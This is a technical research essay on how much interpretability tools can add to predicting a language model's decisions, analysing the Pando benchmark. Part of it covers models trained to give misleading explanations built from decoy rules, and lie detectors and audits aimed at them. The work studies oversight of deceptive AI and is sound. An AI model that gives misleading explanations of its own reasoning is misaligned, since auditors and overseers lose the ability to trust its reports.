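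A tool can supply only a limited amount of information without improving accuracy. If accuracy is a both before and after the tool is added, then by the two limits above, the entropy is at most h(a) before and at least 2(1 − a) ln 2 after. The difference is largest at an accuracy of 80%, where it is 0.223 nats. A tool that supplies more than 0.223 nats must therefore improve accuracy, whatever the baseline. At 0.5 nats, for example, accuracy must rise by at least about 0.20.

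With the tool that reaches this ceiling, the probability of yes starts at 0.8, then rises to 1 in 60% of cases and falls to 0.5 in the other 40%. The evaluator never has a reason to predict no, so accuracy stays at 80%. The tool is still rather useful, because the evaluator now knows which predictions are certain and which are guesses.

This is valuable to an evaluator who may decline to answer. Hellman and Raviv study this option using a rule from earlier work, under which the evaluator declines whenever the probability of the likelier answer is below a threshold. Without the tool, the evaluator cannot tell the inputs apart, so declining some leaves accuracy on the rest at 80%. With the tool, the evaluator can answer 60% of the inputs and be right every time. An auditor who could send the uncertain cases to a human reviewer would want such a tool, even though it doesn't improve accuracy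 when every input needs an answer.

### Where the proof loses ground

The table follows four of the examples through the steps of the proof, from the gain to the bound.

| Example | Gain | Average movement | After Pinsker | After Jensen (the bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flip on every input, tool right 55% of the time | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Certain on half, coin-flips on the rest | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.071 |
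| 75% confident on every input | 0.050 | 0.092 | 0.102 | 0.176 |
| Probability moves from 0.8 to 0.9 or 0.7 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.127 | 0.127 |

Replacing the gain with the movement introduces no error when the evaluator starts at 0.5, since every movement is then away from 0.5. The error is largest when the tool shifts a probability without reversing the prediction. In the last row, this replacement accounts for nearly all of the error.

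Pinsker's inequality gives a tight bound on small movements in probability near 0.5 and a loose one near certainty. Suppose a reading lowers the probability of a yes from 0.01 to 0. The divergence is about 0.01 nats, so Pinsker's inequality limits the movement to at most 0.071, about seven times its actual size. A refined form in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) is tighter when the probability falls from a low starting value q. In this form, the divergence is at least the squared movement divided by 2q, which limits the movement here to 0.014. There is no general limit on how loose Pinsker's inequality can be. *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012) points out that two distributions can be arbitrarily close in total variation while the divergence between them is infinite.

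Jensen's inequality doesn't loosen the bound when every reading on every input carries the same divergence, but it loosens it a lot when a few readings carry most of the information. In the third row, eleven readings in twelve carry 0.007 nats each and the twelfth carries 0.67, so applying the inequality raises the limit from 0.102 to 0.176.

The best-known alternative to Pinsker's inequality, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, doesn't help here. According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), it gives a smaller upper limit on total variation distance than Pinsker's only when the divergence exceeds 1.594 nats, and the information about a yes-or-no decision never exceeds 0.693 nats. Omanwar, Alajaji and Linder (2025), in *Bounds on the Excess Minimum Risk via Generalized Information Divergence Measures*, replace mutual information with related measures that have an adjustable parameter, and some settings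 give tighter bounds in their numerical examples. Like mutual information, these measures are above zero whenever the tool's output carries any information about the decision, so none of them can show that a tool never changes the prediction when it only moves the probability from 0.8 to 0.9 or 0.7.

### Scoring probabilities instead of answers

Accuracy depends only on which answer the evaluator thinks is more likely. A score based on the evaluator's probability itself would also credit the tool for moving that probability from 0.8 to 0.9 or 0.7. The most common such score is the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the evaluator gave to the answer that occurs. An evaluator who gave yes a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.105 if the model answers yes and 2.303 if it answers no.

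Under log loss, the best policy is to state one's actual probabilities. The average loss is then the entropy, which is H(Y|Z) with the black-box evidence alone and H(Y|Z,W) with the tool as well. The optimal gain from the tool is the difference between these, which is by definition the conditional mutual information I(Y;W|Z), so no inequality is needed. In the example, the average loss falls from 0.500 to 0.468.

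Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014), in *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, compare the benefit of extra evidence under different scores. They show that under any score, the benefit depends on the shape of a curve that plots the best achievable average score against the evaluator's probability. The tool's readings spread the probability out around its starting value, and the benefit is the curve's average height at the new values minus its height at the old one. For accuracy, the curve is two straight lines that meet at 0.5. Spreading the probability out along one line leaves the average height unchanged, so the tool helps only when some readings move the probability across 0.5. The curve for log loss bends everywhere, so any change in the probability brings a benefit.

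Jiao and colleagues also argue that log loss is the only reasonable choice when there are three or more possible outcomes. They require only that the benefit not increase when we simplify the outcome without discarding anything related to the extra evidence. Accuracy fails this test. Suppose a model refuses a request 40% of the time and otherwise complies, choosing at random between prose and a list. A tool reveals whether the model will refuse, but not which format it will choose. If the evaluator has to predict all three outcomes, the tool raises accuracy from 0.4 to 0.7. If we merge the two formats, it raises accuracy from 0.6 to 1. Merging them discards nothing related to the tool's output, yet the benefit grows from 0.3 to 0.4. The mutual information is 0.673 nats in both cases. Jiao and colleagues prove that only mutual information, or a fixed multiple of it, always passes the test,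 and that the same holds for conditional mutual information when the evaluator has other evidence as well.

With only two outcomes, however, log loss is no longer the only score that meets the theorem's conditions. Any score whose curve is convex and treats the two answers symmetrically meets them, including accuracy. An evaluator who chooses log loss for *Pando*'s yes-or-no task therefore has to justify it by how they want to use the predictions.

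Log loss is exactly the right measure for some uses, including betting. Suppose the evaluator repeatedly bets a share of their capital, at even odds, on the model's next answer. Feder and Merhav note that the best long-run growth rate is one bit per bet minus the entropy in bits. An evaluator with a probability of 0.8 for yes should stake 60% of their capital. With the tool that moves this probability to 0.9 or 0.7, the right stake is 80% or 40%. The evaluator still always bets on yes, but growth rises by 0.032 nats per bet, which typically makes the final capital after a hundred bets about 26 times larger than without the tool.

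For more general investments, Györfi, Linder and Walk (2023) show in *Lossless Transformations and Excess Risk Bounds in Statistical Inference* that extra evidence raises the best long-run growth rate by at most the information it adds. They give this as a case where the square-root bound is not tight, because a small amount of information is much less than its square root.

### Any decision with limited stakes

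Most evaluators want predictions in order to decide something, such as whether to release a model or check an answer by hand. Suppose the evaluator chooses an action and receives a payoff that depends on the action and on the model's decision. If the payoff varies by at most B, then

optimal gain in payoff ≤ B√(½ I(Y;W|Z)).

The proof extends the shorter proof of the accuracy bound, which compared the real situation with one where the tool's output is scrambled. If a payoff varies by at most B, its average differs between the two situations by at most B times the total variation distance between them. Pinsker's inequality again limits that distance to √(½ I(Y;W|Z)). With scrambled output, no policy has a higher average payoff than the best policy without the tool, so with real output no policy can exceed that payoff by more than B√(½ I(Y;W|Z)).

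Accuracy is the case where the payoff is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, so B = 1. Györfi and colleagues prove the general result for any loss with an upper limit and state the accuracy version as a special case. They credit the short proof based on Pinsker's inequality to Or Ordentlich.

The general result is useful because the information doesn't depend on the payoffs. As Györfi and colleagues point out, a single figure for the information therefore covers every decision, including those nobody has thought of yet. If a tool supplies at most 0.0002 nats, an evaluator who ignores it gives up at most 1% of B. The limit is this low only when the tool supplies very little information, though. At 0.02 nats, the possible loss is already 10% of B.

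### A rare behaviour

The choice of payoff matters most when the behaviour is rare. *Pando* avoids this by keeping the two answers roughly balanced. Suppose a model misbehaves on 1% of inputs, and the black-box evidence doesn't help predict which ones. An evaluator who always predicts good behaviour is right 99% of the time. A perfect detector raises this to 100%, a gain of only one percentage point.

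Such a detector supplies all the available information about the decision, but because the decision is so lopsided, this is only 0.056 nats. The square-root bound limits the gain in accuracy to 16.7 points, and the version that uses the baseline limits it to 2.4 points.

Now suppose that missing a case of misbehaviour incurs a loss of 100 and a false alarm incurs a loss of 1. Without the detector, an evaluator who never raises an alarm has an average loss of 1.00 per input. Always raising an alarm reduces this slightly, to 0.99, although those predictions would be right only 1% of the time. The perfect detector reduces the average loss from 0.99 to zero, while adding one percentage point of accuracy. The general bound, with B = 100, allows a reduction of 16.7 where the true reduction is 0.99, so it is very loose here as well.

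The contrast is larger for a more realistic detector that catches 90% of the misbehaviour and gives a false alarm on 5% of the harmless inputs. Harmless inputs are so much more common that only 15% of its alarms are genuine. Good behaviour is still more likely even after an alarm, so the best prediction never changes and the gain in accuracy is exactly zero. Hu and Xing note that, more generally, when one class is very rare and all errors count the same, the most accurate classifier assigns every case to the common class, so its output carries no information about the true class.

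With the unequal costs, the evaluator should act on every alarm. Missed cases then cost an average of 0.10 per input and false alarms 0.05. The detector therefore reduces the total cost from 0.99 to 0.15, or by about 85%, without improving accuracy. It supplies 0.023 nats of information, so the log loss falls from 0.056 to 0.033.

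## When the white-box signal carries no new information

A white-box signal carries no new information when I(Y;W|Z) = 0. The square-root bound is then zero, so the signal can't raise optimal accuracy. This is the extreme case of the elicitation confounder, because an ideal evaluator could have predicted the decision just as well without looking inside the model.

The conditional mutual information is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between P(Y|Z,W) and P(Y|Z), so it is zero exactly when these distributions are the same for every Z and W that can occur. In other words, Y and W are **conditionally independent** given Z. The tool's reading then never changes the evaluator's probability of a yes, so the more likely answer stays the same and Acc*(D,V,W) = Acc*(D,V).

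The same holds for log loss and any other payoff. In the shorter proof of the bound, no predictor could gain from a scrambled version of the tool's output, and here the real output is no more useful than the scrambled one.

### How a signal comes to add nothing

In the two-field example, the model copies either field A or field B, and the transcript doesn't show which. A tool that always identifies the right field improves predictions by 0.347 nats. Several changes to the example reduce this improvement to zero.

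Suppose the tool uses only the transcript, counting how often each field matched the model's answer. The evaluator can do the same count, so the result adds no new information. The same is true of anything a tool computes from the black-box evidence, even if it mixes in random noise.

Tools that read activations can add little or no information beyond the text the model is processing, because activations also encode that text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) tested two methods that use a second language model, the verbalizer, to put activations into words. Patchscopes inserts an activation into the verbalizer's computation, while LIT first trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations. The test questions asked for facts such as a country's currency. With Llama 3.1 8B as both the model being read and the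 verbalizer, LIT was right 64% of the time and Patchscopes 38%. The same model was also right 64% of the time when given only the text. With Ministral 8B, the text alone gave 68%, compared with 61% for LIT and 27% for Patchscopes.

Li and colleagues then trained target models on biographies of invented people. When the verbalizer hadn't seen the biographies and couldn't guess the details from the names, both methods got every question wrong. They also paired a verbalizer that had learned the biographies with a target that had not. A faithful description of the target's activations would have contained none of the facts, but the verbalizer still answered correctly 12% to 50% of the time, depending on the method and the question. Some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses, since each question had few possible answers.

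If the model's explanation already states the rule, and the evaluator knows that it is true, no uncertainty remains for a white-box tool to reduce. But a true explanation can be incomplete. Zhong and colleagues trained their truthful models to cite only the conditions that applied to the input at hand. A tree that checks four fields has 16 combinations of conditions, and explanations of ten answers can cover at most ten of them, so a tool may still add information.

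The transcript might already determine the answer. In the two-field example, an evaluator could learn every answer by trying all four possible inputs, or by making a single query on which the fields disagree. In *Pando*, there are about 16 trillion possible car descriptions, too many to try, but the rules are simple enough that a modest number of answers excludes most of the possible rules. For models that gave no explanation, the measured advantage of relevance patching was about 10 points with three answers in the transcript and 4.7 points with ten.

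Finally, the signal might measure something unrelated to the decision. Suppose a tool measures how strongly a model represents the name of each field. A model that copies A and a model that copies B read the same descriptions, so the measurements may be the same for both. Zhong and colleagues found something similar in the scores that various tools gave to five fields in 80 car models. For the logit lens, the identity of the field explained 47% of the variance in the scores, and whether the field belonged to the model's rule explained only 2% more. For relevance patching, the figures were 3% and 56%. The logit lens scores may still carry some information about the rule, but they give an evaluator little to use.

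### New information and information taken alone

A tool that only repeats what is in a reliable explanation is informative alone but adds nothing to that explanation. A signal can also be useless alone but decisive in combination with other information. Suppose the model reads a single field, A, and a coin toss before training set a hidden switch, B. The model answers yes if exactly one of A and B is yes (Y = A xor B), so the switch determines whether the model copies the field or reverses it. If the evaluator has made no queries, neither the test input alone nor a tool's reading of the switch alone gives any information about the answer. Together they determine it, so the tool adds 0.693 nats, the maximum for a yes-or-no decision. After one query, the evaluator could work out the switch from the model's answer, and the tool would add nothing.

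*Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) calls xor the canonical example of synergistic information, which two sources provide only in combination. The term belongs to a scheme that Williams and Beer (2010) proposed in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*. In their scheme, information is redundant if both sources provide it and unique if only one does. For a tool W and black-box evidence Z, it gives

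I(Y;W) = unique to W + redundant

I(Y;W|Z) = unique to W + synergistic.

The square-root bound uses the quantity in the second equation. None of the parts can be negative, so if the new information is zero, the unique and synergistic parts are both zero. Any information the tool's output contains about the decision is then redundant with the black-box evidence.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the redundant part minus the synergistic part, a difference called interaction information. Redundancy and synergy can occur together, although according to *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016), researchers traditionally took a positive value as a sign of redundancy alone and a negative one as a sign of synergy alone. Suppose a model refuses a request, answers in prose or answers with a list, each with a probability of one third. Its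 explanation reveals whether it will write a list, and a tool reveals whether it will refuse. The tool provides 0.637 nats alone and 0.462 nats to an evaluator who has the explanation. By Williams and Beer's measure, 0.405 nats are redundant, because each source always narrows the three outcomes to two or fewer. Another 0.231 nats are unique to the tool, and 0.231 are synergistic. The drop from 0.637 to 0.462 shows only that there is more redundancy than synergy.

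Ordinary mutual information isn't enough to separate these parts. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) explains that one of them has to be defined first, and the others then follow from it. The choice of definition doesn't affect the bound as long as the two equations above hold, because the bound depends only on the sum of the unique and synergistic parts.

### Several tools at once

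When an evaluator uses two tools, the **chain rule** gives the total information they add:

I(Y;W₁,W₂|Z) = I(Y;W₁|Z) + I(Y;W₂|Z,W₁).

The total information from both tools is what W₁ adds to the black-box evidence, plus what W₂ adds for an evaluator who already has W₁. Changing the order of the tools leaves the total unchanged but can change how much each contributes. If both tools always identify the copied field, the one the evaluator uses first adds 0.347 nats and the other adds nothing.

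Two tools can also add nothing separately but determine the model's answer together. Suppose the two-field model has two internal components, one carrying field A and the other field B, and the assignment varies at random between training runs. One tool shows which component carries A, and another shows which component drives the answer. Neither tool helps on its own, because the evaluator needs both facts to work out which field the model copies. With both, optimal accuracy rises from 0.75 to 1. By the chain rule, all 0.347 nats come from whichever tool the evaluator consults second.

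The bound for a set of tools has to use their joint information, because this can be larger than the sum of their separate contributions. Each predictor in the main *Pando* experiment gets the output of only one method, so a tool that doesn't help there could still help in combination with another. Zhong and colleagues also had an AI agent try to improve the predictor. It tested 78 versions, some of which combined several signals. The best was only one or two points better than relevance patching, which is weak evidence that the tools they tested have little synergy.

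A tool that adds information without improving accuracy on its own may still improve accuracy when combined with another tool. For example, several tools might each identify the copied field correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors.

| Number of tools | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total new information in nats | 0 | 0.096 | 0.160 | 0.206 |
| Optimal accuracy | 0.750 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.948 |

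Adding a second tool doesn't improve accuracy. When the two tools agree, the prediction is the same as before, and when they disagree, the evaluator can only guess. With three tools, the evaluator can follow the majority, which raises accuracy by almost five points over using one tool. An evaluator who discarded the second tool because it didn't improve accuracy would miss this gain, because adding the third tool to the first doesn't improve accuracy either.

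### Explanations that mislead

An explanation is useful to an ideal predictor to the extent that it is reliably related to the rule, even if it is false. Suppose every model in the two-field example names the field that it does not copy. A predictor who knows this infers that the model copies the other field and is right every time, so no white-box tool can improve the predictions. An evaluator who trusts the explanations is right when the fields agree and wrong when they disagree, which gives an accuracy of 0.50, compared with 0.75 for one who ignores the explanations.

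*The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* (2014) states that, to get the highest expected reward from any signal, an agent has to know or estimate how likely each state of the world is and how the signal depends on the state. The trusting evaluator is wrong about how the signal depends on the state.

If a share m of the models name the wrong field and the rest name the right one, optimal accuracy is ½ + ½ max(m, 1 − m). This is lowest, at 0.75, when m is one half and the explanation by itself carries no information.

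Suppose the evaluator now gets a lie detector that reads the model's activations and always reports correctly whether the explanation is false. Without an explanation from the model, the detector's output would carry no information about which field the model copies. Combined with an explanation that is false half the time, it identifies the field and adds 0.347 nats. If the evaluator already knew that every explanation was false, or that every one was true, the detector would add nothing. An evaluator should therefore expect the most from such a tool when it is hard to predict whether the model's explanations are true.

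The misleading explanations in *Pando* reveal less, because knowing which fields are wrong doesn't immediately identify the right ones. Zhong and colleagues built each decoy rule from the same number of fields as the real rule, with no overlap. A predictor who knows this can exclude every field in the decoy. That leaves nine of the ten fields for a one-field rule, and 15 of the 210 possible sets of fields for a four-field rule.

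The training method should also leave a clue that an explanation is false, because the model pairs the real rule's answer with the decoy rule's reason. If the decoy rule uses only the brand, the model should sometimes answer "yes" because the car is a BMW and sometimes "no" for the same reason. With one-field rules and a model that has learned this pattern perfectly, only about one in 256 transcripts with ten explanations would contain no such contradiction. An ideal predictor could therefore usually spot the decoy without a warning, but the real predictor did slightly worse with the misleading explanations than with no explanation.

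### Summaries of activations

Most white-box tools show the evaluator a summary of the activations, and the **data processing inequality** limits what such a summary can contain. If a tool computes W′ from W, possibly with added randomness that has nothing to do with the decision, then

I(Y;W′|Z) ≤ I(Y;W|Z).

The proof applies the chain rule in both orders:

I(Y;W|Z) + I(Y;W′|Z,W) = I(Y;W′|Z) + I(Y;W|Z,W′).

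The second term on the left is zero because a summary of W adds no information once W is known. The last term on the right can't be negative, so the inequality follows.

If the activations carry no new information, no summary of them does either. But a summary may carry no new information even when the activations do, because it can leave out the part that matters. In *Pando*, relevance patching improved predictions and the logit lens did not, on the same models and inputs. The models' internals therefore contained useful information that was either missing from the logit lens's output or too hard for the predictor to extract from it.

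The condition on added randomness matters for verbalizers. If the verbalizer is a copy of the target model, its weights carry information about how the target behaves, so it could predict the target's answers from the text while ignoring the activations. This amounts to querying the model again, and the evaluator should count the result as black-box evidence.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues used the inequality to argue that a language model's activations contain no more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself. In BERT, the early language model they studied, a sentence determines the activations. Under a mild assumption, the activations also determine the sentence, so the two carry the same information.

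Pimentel and colleagues also measured how much information BERT's activations add to a baseline that uses each word but not its context, and proved that this quantity is a conditional mutual information. For parts of speech, the activations added information over the stronger of two baselines in only five of eleven languages. The estimate for Turkish was −4.2% of the initial uncertainty. The true value can't be negative, and Pimentel and colleagues attribute such results to the difficulty of training the classifiers on limited data.

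White-box tools can still help predict a model's decisions despite this argument. Unlike a sentence's grammar, which depends only on the sentence, a decision also depends on the model's weights, which the evaluator doesn't know. The same ten car descriptions produce different activations in models with different rules, so the activations can reveal information about a model's rule that isn't in the descriptions.

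### Comparing two tools

An evaluator choosing between two tools will not always get more accurate predictions from the one that supplies more information. The tool that moved the probability of a yes from 0.8 to either 1 or 0.5 supplied 0.223 nats but left accuracy at 0.80. Suppose another tool moves the probability from 0.8 to 0.9 in 80% of cases and to 0.4 in the rest. It supplies only 0.106 nats but raises accuracy to 0.84, because the evaluator can predict no when the probability falls to 0.4.

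One signal is at least as good as another for every possible decision if adding noise to the first can produce the second. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) proved the converse for a quantity with two possible values, such as a yes-or-no decision. Sherman and Stein extended the equivalence to quantities with more values, for signals with finitely many outputs, and Blackwell (1953) removed the restriction on outputs in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*. Neither tool in the example is a noisy version of the other, so which is better depends on the evaluator's payoffs. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017) show in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* that a signal can carry less information than another whatever the prior probabilities are, and still be better for some decisions.

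### What a zero leaves open

A white-box tool can correctly identify part of a model's mechanism without improving predictions of its behaviour. When a reliable explanation already names the copied field, a tool that identifies the same field is correct but adds no new information. It would still be useful to an evaluator who doubted the explanation. A tool may also measure something other than how the model will decide. For example, detecting whether a model recognises a test may not help predict which cars the model will recommend.

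A tool that adds nothing after one number of queries may still add something after another. More queries usually leave less for a tool to add, but they can also make its output useful. Suppose a model reads a field with two possible values and follows one of four equally likely rules: always yes, always no, copy the field, or reverse it. A tool reports whether the model gives the same answer for both values. Before any queries, the report doesn't help predict the answer to a test input. After a query on one value, the report determines the answer for the other, and the tool adds 0.347 nats on average across the two values. After queries on both values, the tool adds nothing.

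The result also depends on which models and inputs the evaluator considers. If the conditional mutual information is zero, the tool adds nothing in any situation that can arise in that population, but it may still help in situations outside it. Suppose the test inputs in the two-field example resemble the transcript, so that A and B always agree. The evaluator can then predict every answer, and no tool adds information. If the model later receives inputs on which the fields disagree, a tool that identifies the copied field adds 0.693 nats on each of them. An auditor looking for behaviour that appears only in unusual circumstances faces much the same problem, because a test set without those circumstances would make any tool look worthless.

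## The Pando experiment and how far it tests the bound

Zhong and colleagues built *Pando* to measure what white-box tools add while controlling how much the model's own explanation reveals. All 720 models start from Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight language model from Google. They trained each one on 100,000 examples with LoRA, a method that adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Of the 720 models, 240 give no explanation, 240 give a true one and 240 give a misleading one.

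The training descriptions came from about 1,000 templates per scenario. The test descriptions use wording that appears in none of them, so a model cannot rely on the phrasing. Each model has 100 test inputs, half with the answer yes and half with the answer no, and it follows its tree on all of them. Ten of these inputs, chosen at random, form the transcript.

Two other language models make the predictions. GPT-5.1 reads the ten examples and any extra evidence, then writes a rule in plain English. GPT-4.1 applies the rule to the other ninety descriptions without seeing the examples or the tool's output. The instructions are the same for every tool, so differences in accuracy should come from the extra evidence.

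### Accuracy with and without the tools

The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, over the 240 models in each set-up. The 90% confidence intervals extend 2.0 to 2.4 points on either side of each figure. "Token similarity" is a method related to the logit lens that lists the words whose input representations most resemble an activation.

| Evidence added to the ten answers | No explanation | True explanation | Misleading explanation |
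|---|---|---|---|
| None (queries alone) | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Token similarity | 74.6 | 73.5 | 75.1 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

A true explanation raises accuracy by 8.8 points over queries alone, and a misleading one lowers it by 1.9 points. Relevance patching beats queries alone in all three set-ups, by 4.7, 6.4 and 3.7 points, and plain gradient attribution does so by just under 3 points. The other four tools are at most half a point better than queries alone, and circuit tracing is 2.3 points worse when explanations are true.

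Scores are reliably comparable only within a column, because each set-up has its own models with their own randomly drawn trees. The predictor that uses only queries scores two points lower in the middle column than in the others, although it never sees an explanation. The trees in that group were probably harder by chance.

Zhong and colleagues show higher figures on the project's website, such as 81.7% for relevance patching on models without explanations. They label the chart as held-out accuracy, but the numbers match an average over all 100 inputs that counts the ten known answers as correct. The stored results in their released code also cover all 100 inputs, so anyone who reanalyses them has to remove the ten inputs with known answers first.

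The result for relevance patching is fairly robust to changes in format. Zhong and colleagues trained more car models on a single fixed wording and on plain lists of fields and values. Relevance patching beat queries alone in every combination of format and explanation, but its lead ranged from 1.1 to 6.3 points.

### Knowing the fields without knowing the answer

On models that give no explanation, relevance patching adds 2.2 points when the tree checks one field, 6.5 with two, 6.4 with three and 3.6 with four. One-field rules leave little room for improvement because queries alone already reach 94.4%. With four fields, relevance patching reaches only 60.8%. A simple program that copies the answer of the most similar example gets 59.0%, slightly more than the 57.2% that the two language models get from the same ten examples.

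The lead over queries alone also narrows as the number of queries grows. Zhong and colleagues tested 3, 5, 10, 20 and 50 queries. With 3 queries, the lead was a little over 10 points both for models with misleading explanations and for models without explanations.

Relevance patching is much better at identifying the fields in a rule than at predicting answers. Zhong and colleagues compare the fields named in each written rule with the fields that affect the model's output. They count a field as relevant if giving it new random values changes the answer more than 1% of the time. Precision is the share of named fields that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant fields that the rule names. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are high.

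| F1 score for the fields, in per cent | No explanation | True explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries alone | 61.6 | 60.1 | 64.2 |
| The model's explanation | 65.7 | 80.5 | 56.2 |
| Relevance patching | 78.4 | 75.7 | 75.6 |

Without explanations, relevance patching beats queries alone by 16.8 points on F1 score, compared with 4.7 on accuracy. The contrast is greatest for models whose trees check four fields, where it leads by 22.7 points on F1 but only 3.6 on accuracy. On those models, 81% of the fields GPT-5.1 names with relevance patching are relevant, compared with 50% with queries alone. But GPT-5.1's rules still leave out more than half of the relevant fields.

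Even a complete list of fields would not be enough to predict the answers. A four-field tree has 15 checks and 16 outcomes, which inputs reach about equally often. Ten random examples cover only 7.6 of these outcomes on average, so an evaluator who knew every check would still have no matching example for just over half of the test inputs. Guessing those at random would give an overall accuracy of about 74%, and knowing that the yes and no answers are balanced would add a few points. The bound depends on information about the decision, and a tool can reveal a lot about a rule but much less about its answers.

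### What each tool responds to

Zhong and colleagues explain the differences between tools by what their scores depend on. In the comparison of 80 car models described earlier, whether a field belonged to the rule explained 56% of the variance in relevance patching's scores. It explained 19% of the variance for gradient attribution and between 0.1% and 2% for three ways of ranking autoencoder features.

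For each of the ten fields, the researchers then measured how often the field's score was higher in a model that used the field than in one that did not. Chance is 50%. Relevance patching averaged 90% and gradient attribution 85%, while the logit lens and the autoencoder methods averaged 50% or 51%. For colour, the logit lens was at 22%, so its scores tended to be lower in models that used colour.

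The autoencoder output for the used BMW suggests why. One feature is labelled "describing condition", and condition was the field that decided the answer. But the output also included strong features for car brands and vehicle safety, which the rule ignores. Such features become active when a description mentions their topic, so the evaluator cannot tell from them which topics affect the decision.

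These tests used particular summaries of each tool's output. For the autoencoders, Zhong and colleagues added up the features whose labels mentioned a field, which misses any information in features with poor labels. The activations, and even the full lists of features, may therefore still contain new information about the decision.

The tools may also have been at a disadvantage. The autoencoders and circuit-tracing components came from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained on the original Gemma models, and Zhong and colleagues did not retrain them on the 720 fine-tuned models. Retraining would have taken a lot of compute, and it could have given the tools many more of each model's answers than the other predictors had.

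The Pando experiment mixed general text into the training of some models to try to keep them closer to the original. It tested two mixtures on 60 car models each, with trees of up to three fields. With web text, queries alone scored 78.4%, the autoencoder method 80.1% and the logit lens 82.8%. With instruction-following data, the autoencoder method was half a point behind queries alone and the logit lens about one point behind. Sixty models are too few to tell whether the logit lens benefited from the web text. Relevance patching stayed ahead of queries alone with both mixtures.

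### No main predictor had both the explanation and a tool

The theorem requires a predictor that has the transcript, the explanation and a tool's output together. In *Pando*'s main experiment, some predictors had a tool's output and one had the explanation, but none had both.

| | Evidence compared |
|---|---|
| The theorem | (D, V, W) with (D, V) |
| A tool against queries alone | (D, W) with D |
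| An explanation against queries alone | (D, V) with D |
| A tool against an explanation | (D, W) with (D, V) |

When explanations were true, the predictor got 81.8% of answers right with the explanation, more than with any single tool (relevance patching gave 79.4%). On the website, Zhong and colleagues conclude that in this case "interpretability tools add nothing beyond what the model already says". The experiment doesn't establish that, because the explanation and a tool might contain the same information, or each might contain something the other lacks. The predictor with the explanation still got 18.2% of answers wrong, which leaves room for a tool to help.

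The theorem implies that a tool can add little when the explanation already determines most answers. The gain should therefore be smaller on the models with true explanations, if the predictors are given those explanations. In the experiment, the gain of relevance patching over queries alone was largest on those models, at 6.4 points. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because neither predictor was given the explanation.

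On models without explanations, the comparison is closer to the one in the theorem because V is mostly empty. V isn't quite empty in effect, since prefilling "yes, because" raised accuracy by 1.4 points even on these models. This may be because some of them could put part of the rule into words without having learned to explain it.

On models with misleading explanations, leaving out V removes evidence that an ideal predictor could use to rule out the decoy fields. GPT-5.1 instead tended to be misled by the decoys. Zhong and colleagues found that its rules mentioned decoy fields at a rate of 21.8%, compared with 15.2% expected by chance. For relevance patching, whose predictor did not see the explanations, the figures were 5.7% and 5.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

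### An automated search for better predictors

Zhong and colleagues came closest to the missing comparison in a search they ran with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Over about 25 hours, and for roughly $600 in model costs, the agent wrote and tested the 78 versions of the predictor mentioned earlier, using only car models that give no explanation. The researchers then tried the resulting predictor on the other scenarios and on models with misleading explanations.

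The first version combined a prefilled explanation with gradient attribution and scored 78.0%. Replacing gradient attribution with relevance patching added 0.8 points. After that, the agent mostly found better ways to use the same evidence. It added a list of simple rules, each using a single field and the threshold that best fitted the ten answers, and a prompt instructing GPT-5.1 to check its rule against every example. A two-line instruction to start with one or two fields added 0.6 points. The agent also tried and discarded more than 45 other ideas, including autoencoder features, attention weights and classifiers trained on activations.

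The final version reached 82.7% on car models without explanations, compared with 80.7% for relevance patching alone and 75.8% for the explanation alone. On models with misleading explanations, it reached 79.5%, compared with 78.7% and 73.1%. The researchers report no result for models with true explanations, which would have been the most informative case for the theorem.

Some of the improvement over the explanation alone came from the better prompt and the list of candidate rules, so the total doesn't measure what the tool adds. The explanation also changed. The final predictor runs relevance patching first, and if one field scores more than 1.5 times as high as the next, it adds that field's name to the text the model has to continue. In one printed example, the model's reason is "no, because the mpg is 35". Fuel economy had the highest score by a wide margin, so the model would have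 received "no, because the mpg", with the field's name supplied by the white-box tool, and added only the value. The bound assumes that V stays fixed when W is added, so it doesn't cover gains that come from changing V.

One example also shows how a better prompt can lead to useful information being left out. A model's rule used colour, horsepower and drivetrain, and all three were at the top of the list of field scores. GPT-5.1 wrote a rule with only colour and drivetrain, and prediction accuracy was 75%. The prompt included an instruction to add complexity only if necessary, and two fields already explained most of the ten answers.

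### Tree voting

Unlike the theorem's ideal predictors, the real ones sometimes lost accuracy when they received more evidence. Circuit tracing produced so much output that Zhong and colleagues had to cut it to about 200,000 tokens to fit GPT-5.1's context window. GPT-5.1 did worse with this output than without it in two of the three set-ups. Sheshadri and colleagues likewise found that tools that provide accurate evidence often fail to improve the performance of AI agents conducting audits.

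A real predictor may also fail to use all the information in the transcript. Zhong and colleagues' tree-voting program shows how much this matters. It draws 200,000 random decision trees, 50,000 at each depth from one to four, and discards any tree that disagrees with any of the ten answers. A tree unrelated to the true one has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching ten balanced yes-or-no answers, so about 200 trees should typically survive. The program then predicts each new answer by a majority vote of the surviving trees.

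| Accuracy in per cent, with 90% confidence interval | No explanation | True explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries alone | 75.0 ± 2.3 | 73.0 ± 2.3 | 75.0 ± 2.3 |
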